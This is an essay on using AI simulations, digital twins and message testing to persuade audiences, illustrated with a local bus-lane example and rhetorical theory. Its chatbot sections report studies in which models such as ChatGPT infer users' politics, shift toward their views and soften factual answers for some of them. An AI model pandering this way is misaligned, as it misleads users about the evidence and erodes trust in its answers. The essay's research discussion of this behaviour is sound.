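Simulation is most promising for estimating the average response of a large segment. The campaign could compare several messages on synthetic drivers and non-drivers, discard the weakest, and test the others on real people. The simulation should be more accurate on familiar issues. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A local car ban would be one of these less prominent questions. They published the study through Verasight, a firm that surveys real people and so has an interest in the result.

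Differences between segments are harder to simulate. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave language models eight of a person's earlier answers along with that person's demographic profile, somebody else's, or none. The person's own profile added little to predictions of individual answers. For the open models they tested, census records or invented profiles produced most of the same improvement in population averages. Comparisons between groups improved only with the person's own profile, and the models still made groups look more alike than they were. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but reduced or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups.

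Using real profiles also puts respondents' privacy at risk. In one of the surveys, four demographic details uniquely identified 0.1% of respondents, the eight earlier answers identified 18%, and all twelve together identified 90%.

A synthetic sample can get the average right and still miss minority views entirely. In the European study, 20.1% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, but only 0.1% of the synthetic answers did. A campaign that wanted to test a message on such people would find only about one in a synthetic sample of 1,000. It could adjust the sample so that each answer had the right share, but this would not show why uninterested people feel as they do or which message might reach them. Pew Research Center also warns that AI estimates understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

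Predicting one person's response is the hardest task, and tailoring a message to an individual requires it. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, in which 301 young American smokers each rated ten messages about quitting. The digital twins were language models that received a person's profile and seven of their ratings, then predicted the other three. They predicted the exact rating out of five 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. Language models without the person's earlier ratings were right at most 39% of the time.

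This is better evidence for individual prediction than most of the survey research offers, although the twins were still wrong more than half the time. Some of their advantage may come simply from differences in how generously people rate things. A twin built from one person's seven "very good" ratings can predict the same rating for an eighth message without modeling what makes a message work for that person. Han and colleagues did not compare the twins with a rule that predicts each person's usual rating. To build a similar twin of Nora, the campaign would first have to get her to rate several of its messages.

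## Can automated personalised persuasion stand in for understanding an audience?

The campaign would not learn why Nora opposes the car ban even from a digital twin that predicted all her ratings correctly. Whether it needs to know depends on what it means by understanding her. It could mean predicting how she will respond to a message, or how she would respond in a new situation, such as the council exempting hospital visitors. It could also mean knowing her reasons, described in a way she would recognise as her own. A system might predict responses to messages well without being able to do the other two.

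### A popular bus driver

Suppose a town council wants to put a bus lane on the high street, and 60% of residents oppose it. The council tests several messages on random groups of residents. The winner is a photo of a popular local driver with the words "Help Marta get you home on time". The council doesn't know whether opponents are afraid of losing parking spaces or of cars diverting past the primary school. In this invented example, the messages have the same effect either way:

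| Support for the bus lane | If opponents fear losing parking | If opponents fear traffic by the school |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 40% | 40% |
| Message about journey times | 42% | 42% |
| Photo of Marta | 46% | 46% |
| Photo of Marta and a new car park | 65% | 46% |

The message test produces only the first three rows. It tells the council which message to send, but not whether a car park would help. The council could test the car park too, but only if somebody had already thought of parking as a possible reason. Personalisation would not solve this problem. Even if a system discovered that the message about Marta works best on pensioners and the one about journey times works best on commuters, the council would still not know what either group objects to.

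Knowing why people object to the bus lane would probably help the council predict the effect of a car park, but knowing their reasons isn't the same as predicting the effect. A model with data from 200 other bus lanes might predict it well without explaining why people object. And a resident who sincerely gives parking as their reason may still oppose the bus lane after the car park is built.

### The case for testing

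A campaign that needs votes within days may not care why a message works. It can also point out that the people it would otherwise pay to understand voters are poor judges of what persuades them. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, estimating how far each of 172 messages on 21 issues changed people's opinions. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), practitioners had actually used these messages, for example in voter guides, and 23,167 people read either messages on three issues or none.

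The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the messages' effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. Experience and expertise in the issue made no difference, although 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, notes that the experts also disagreed with one another.

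The experiment produced fewer than 400 observations per message on average, so the measured effects are uncertain, and even a perfect judge would have seemed wrong about some of them. Expertise also helps in some cases. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, though every group overestimated the effects.

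Tests can find differences that experts miss. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. In the 2020 presidential race, the average ad changed respondents' stated vote choice by 0.8 percentage points, and the true effects varied across ads with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

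Those two numbers give a rough value for testing. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of five ads will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

0.8 + 1.16 × 0.3 ≈ 1.15 points

A campaign that guessed which of its five ads to run would expect an effect of 0.8 points, so a perfect test would raise the effect by about 44%. Real tests are less accurate, so they would raise it by less. Simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budgets on testing. Three of the eight researchers work for Swayable, which sells these tests, but the team analysed its complete archive, so campaigns could not hide disappointing results.

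This is a good argument for testing but a much weaker one for personalisation, because the winning ad in the calculation goes to everyone. Stafford reports that Broockman thinks campaigns put too much effort into personalising messages and too little into testing them, which fits the small gains from tailoring in most of the political experiments. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* also found, across eight experiments, that matching canvassers to people by race, age or gender did not reliably improve persuasion, though many practitioners assume it does.

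### When the situation changes

Hewitt and colleagues also coded the ads for features that academics and campaigners believe are persuasive, such as a negative tone, new facts or testimonials. These features explained very little of the variation in the ads' effects. Features that predicted success in races below presidential level in 2018 did not predict it in similar races in 2020, so a system that had learned what persuades voters from the 2018 races would have misjudged ads in 2020.

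Results can go out of date faster than that. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a message appealing to reciprocity seemed to increase people's intention to follow health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic. About two weeks later, the researchers repeated the study under nearly identical conditions and found no significant effect. The first result may have been a false positive, or Americans may have made up their minds about the pandemic in the meantime. The researchers could not tell which, and campaigners who had only test results would have the same difficulty.

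Supporters of testing can answer that the campaign should test again. Retesting works for a national campaign with money and time, but the bus lane council has neither. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 42% and 46% support at the usual significance level, it would need about 2,400 residents for each message. A small town may not have that many adults willing to answer a survey. Knocking on 50 doors and asking people what they object to would be much cheaper, and might reveal the problem with the school.

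### What the speaker should know

The idea that persuaders must understand their audience is at least as old as Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC. Book II argues that to make people angry, a speaker has to know what state of mind angry people are in, whom they get angry with, and what about. Aristotle explains anger as a response to an undeserved slight. If residents resent the bus lane because the council ignored their last petition, Marta's photo doesn't address that slight and could add to it.

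Book II then describes the characters of the young, the old, people in their prime, and the well-born, rich and powerful. The old, for instance, are cautious and suspicious. These descriptions look a lot like modern audience segments, including their stereotypes. In Book I, Aristotle says that rhetoric deals with what persuades kinds of people, rather than what seems plausible to a particular person such as Socrates. So he does not support the view that a persuader must understand each individual. But he does hold that a persuader needs to know what causes an audience's feelings, and a table of winning messages doesn't contain that information.

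Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca revived this approach in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). They define an audience as everyone the speaker wants to influence, and argue that a speaker must start from premises the audience already accepts. A speaker always constructs their own picture of the audience, and that picture may be wrong. A digital twin is also such a picture, and it may not resemble the person even though it is built from the 500 answers.

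Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also distinguish persuading a particular audience from convincing a "universal" one, roughly by offering arguments that any reasonable person should accept. Private tailoring makes it easy to ignore the universal audience. The council could tell drivers that the bus lane will speed up cars and tell cyclists that it will slow cars down. Each message might do well in its own test, but both would fail if drivers and cyclists compared them.

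The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas goes further in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), separating speech that seeks agreement from speech that seeks an effect. Someone who seeks agreement implicitly claims that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and the listener can challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. Someone acting "strategically" treats the listener's response as a result to bring about. Choosing Marta's photo only because it raises support is strategic in this sense, however accurate the system's predictions are. The photo makes almost no claim that a resident could dispute, and a resident with a good objection can't change the plan by responding to the photo.

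### Testing Habermas on language models

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) applied Habermas's theory to arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. They had three older language models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, reply to the same posts. Software then scored each reply for nine social purposes, such as sharing knowledge, showing trust or pointing out similarities.

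Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". Successful human replies rarely did. Successful human replies had 84% higher odds of sharing knowledge than unsuccessful ones, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity. Compared with successful human replies, the models' replies had 47% lower odds of sharing knowledge and 39% lower odds of expressing similarity.

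When crowdworkers compared GPT-3.5-turbo's replies with successful human replies, they judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 of 100 cases. This is weak evidence that the model was more persuasive, because the posters never saw its replies and Broockman and colleagues' experiment suggests that people are bad at guessing what will persuade someone else.

The study also can't show whether the models were seeking agreement in Habermas's sense, because it measured wording, and a friend and a con artist can both say "I understand your perspective". The instructions told the models that they had one chance to change the poster's view, which asked them to influence the poster rather than to seek agreement.

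### People do this too

Much human persuasion would fail Habermas's standard as well. *We're led by stupid people*, an article on Donald Trump's rhetoric, notes that campaign speeches aim to influence attitudes and actions, and that nobody requires every statement in them to be logically defensible. *Schumpeter's picture of economic and political institutions* contrasts a teacher, who expects critical debate, with a lawyer, who may knowingly use a fallacy to win over a judge. It considers the courtroom fair because both sides know that such tricks are possible. It also notes that modern advertising often tries to change beliefs implicitly, through emotional messages.

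The objection to seeking only an effect applies to consultants as much as to software, so replacing them with software may lose little. But a canvasser who sets out only to win votes can still report that half the street is worried about the school, while an ad system that records only clicks cannot. People also usually know that a canvasser or an advertiser wants something from them, and they may be less careful with a chatbot that appears to give neutral advice.

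### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can respond to someone's politics without trying to persuade them. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT-4o and Grok infer users' politics and adjust their answers to match. Instead of recruiting human users, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five political characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines, and the researchers ran each combination of character and tone 100 times.

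The characters never stated their ideology, but they argued for their views. They ended the conversation with one codeword if they thought they had convinced the chatbot and another if they thought they never would. The researchers then asked the chatbot the same factual questions in every session.

The abstract of *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This figure probably overstates the problem. The characters were told to persuade, so a chatbot may have been responding to their arguments rather than their politics. Some of them also argued for well-supported positions, such as the safety of vaccines, which a chatbot should agree with.

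Answers to the identical questions are better evidence. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election, ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" to the right-wing populist in roughly 60–70% of conversations, and to centrists and liberals in more than 85%. The softer answers typically mentioned "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to almost everyone. Bisbee and colleagues say confrontational users received the most pandering, but the agreement rates they report appear to be lower for those users, so the effect of tone is unclear.

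The chatbots also applied their political guesses to other subjects. The five characters should each have received about 20% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants, but the progressive one received 39%. This is a stereotype about progressives, and someone's views on immigration are a poor guide to what they like to eat.

DeepSeek argued more clearly and consistently than most people, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. They also checked 7,674 real conversations for politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", and scored the wording from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. Some of this may be ordinary politeness, since people also tend to reuse each other's words. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which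 are now old.

Newer models also adjust their positions to the user, at least when users state their politics. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's stated ideology explained about 18% of the variation in Claude Haiku 5.5's positions and 10% in GPT-6 Luna's, after allowing for other attributes. Each other attribute explained less than 1%. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, reports that researchers at Brazil's State University of Campinas found the same tendency in all 21 models they tested.

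Agreement with the user is only part of the explanation. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users argued with four open models. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. The models were therefore sensitive to something about people's reasons as well as their conclusions. But favouring one set of reasons is different from understanding both, and training the models on different articles could largely erase or reverse the preference.

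### What agreement costs the user

Pandering may not change anyone's opinion. In an experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), language models influenced voters when researchers told the models to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect when the models behaved normally. Pandering can still leave people less well informed, as the economic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* shows.

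Suppose Nora asks a chatbot whether the car ban will reduce pollution, and the evidence is equally likely to point either way. If the evidence says the ban won't work, the chatbot tells her so. If the evidence says it will, the chatbot admits this half the time and otherwise tells her what she would like to hear. When she hears that the ban won't work, the chance that this is what the evidence says is:

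0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

If Nora knows that the chatbot is pandering to her, she will be only two-thirds sure, and will have learned less than she would have from an honest adviser. If she doesn't know, she will treat the matter as settled. In both cases, the chatbot only had to guess that she opposes the ban, without knowing why.

### Five days of personal advice

How people see a chatbot may also depend less on the information it has about them than on talking to it every day. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model with no personal information, one given summaries of the previous days' conversations, or one given a profile based on a long questionnaire.

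People rated both personalised models as knowing them better and adapting to them more than the model that knew nothing about them, but they did not feel closer to the personalised models. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, and ratings of the model's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14.

After the first session, people with either personalised model were less willing to take its advice. The model with memory had nothing to remember at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have caused this reluctance. Over the five days, the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the model with memory, though they did not report more intimate conversations.

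The increases over time are less certain than the comparisons between models. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of repeated use from other influences, such as growing familiarity with the questionnaire or the daily change of topic. The study does not contradict Bisbee and colleagues' results, because its models used facts that people had supplied and were told not to speculate about anything else. It also concerned relationships instead of politics, and did not test whether the models agreed with people too readily. However, it suggests that a feeling of closeness is poor evidence that a system knows anything about the person.

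### What a system would have to do

To show that it can predict responses, a system must forecast the reactions of people who were not in its data, and do so better than a simple rule such as sending everyone the single best message. The test must assign messages at random, because an ad platform's choice of audience can make a message look more effective than it is. Current digital twins, which simulate specific people, fall well short of this standard for individuals, but ordinary experiments can already predict average responses. A campaign that needs only those averages doesn't have to understand why people respond as they do.

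Prediction in a new situation requires a harder test, in which the system makes its forecast before the change happens. The council could use it to forecast how support will change if the bus lane avoids the school, or in the week after a bus strike, and then survey residents to check. For election ads, researchers could train a system on results from 2018 and score it only on those from 2020. Hewitt and colleagues' findings suggest that a system that had learned only the features of successful ads would do badly.

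To learn people's reasons, a system would have to ask for them, because clicks and angry replies on X record reactions without explaining them. It could then summarise each resident's objection and let them correct it. A resident's approval would be weak evidence that the summary was accurate, because almost anyone will accept "you care about your community", and a chatbot that panders will produce plenty of such sentences. A better test would show each resident two unlabelled summaries, their own and one written for another opponent of similar age who travels the same way, and ask which was theirs. If the summaries captured only that both people opposed the bus lane, residents would pick their own about half the time.

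People can be mistaken about their own reasons, so the council should also check whether opposition falls when it addresses their stated objections. Habermas would also ask that the council be willing to move the bus lane if the residents turn out to be right about the school.
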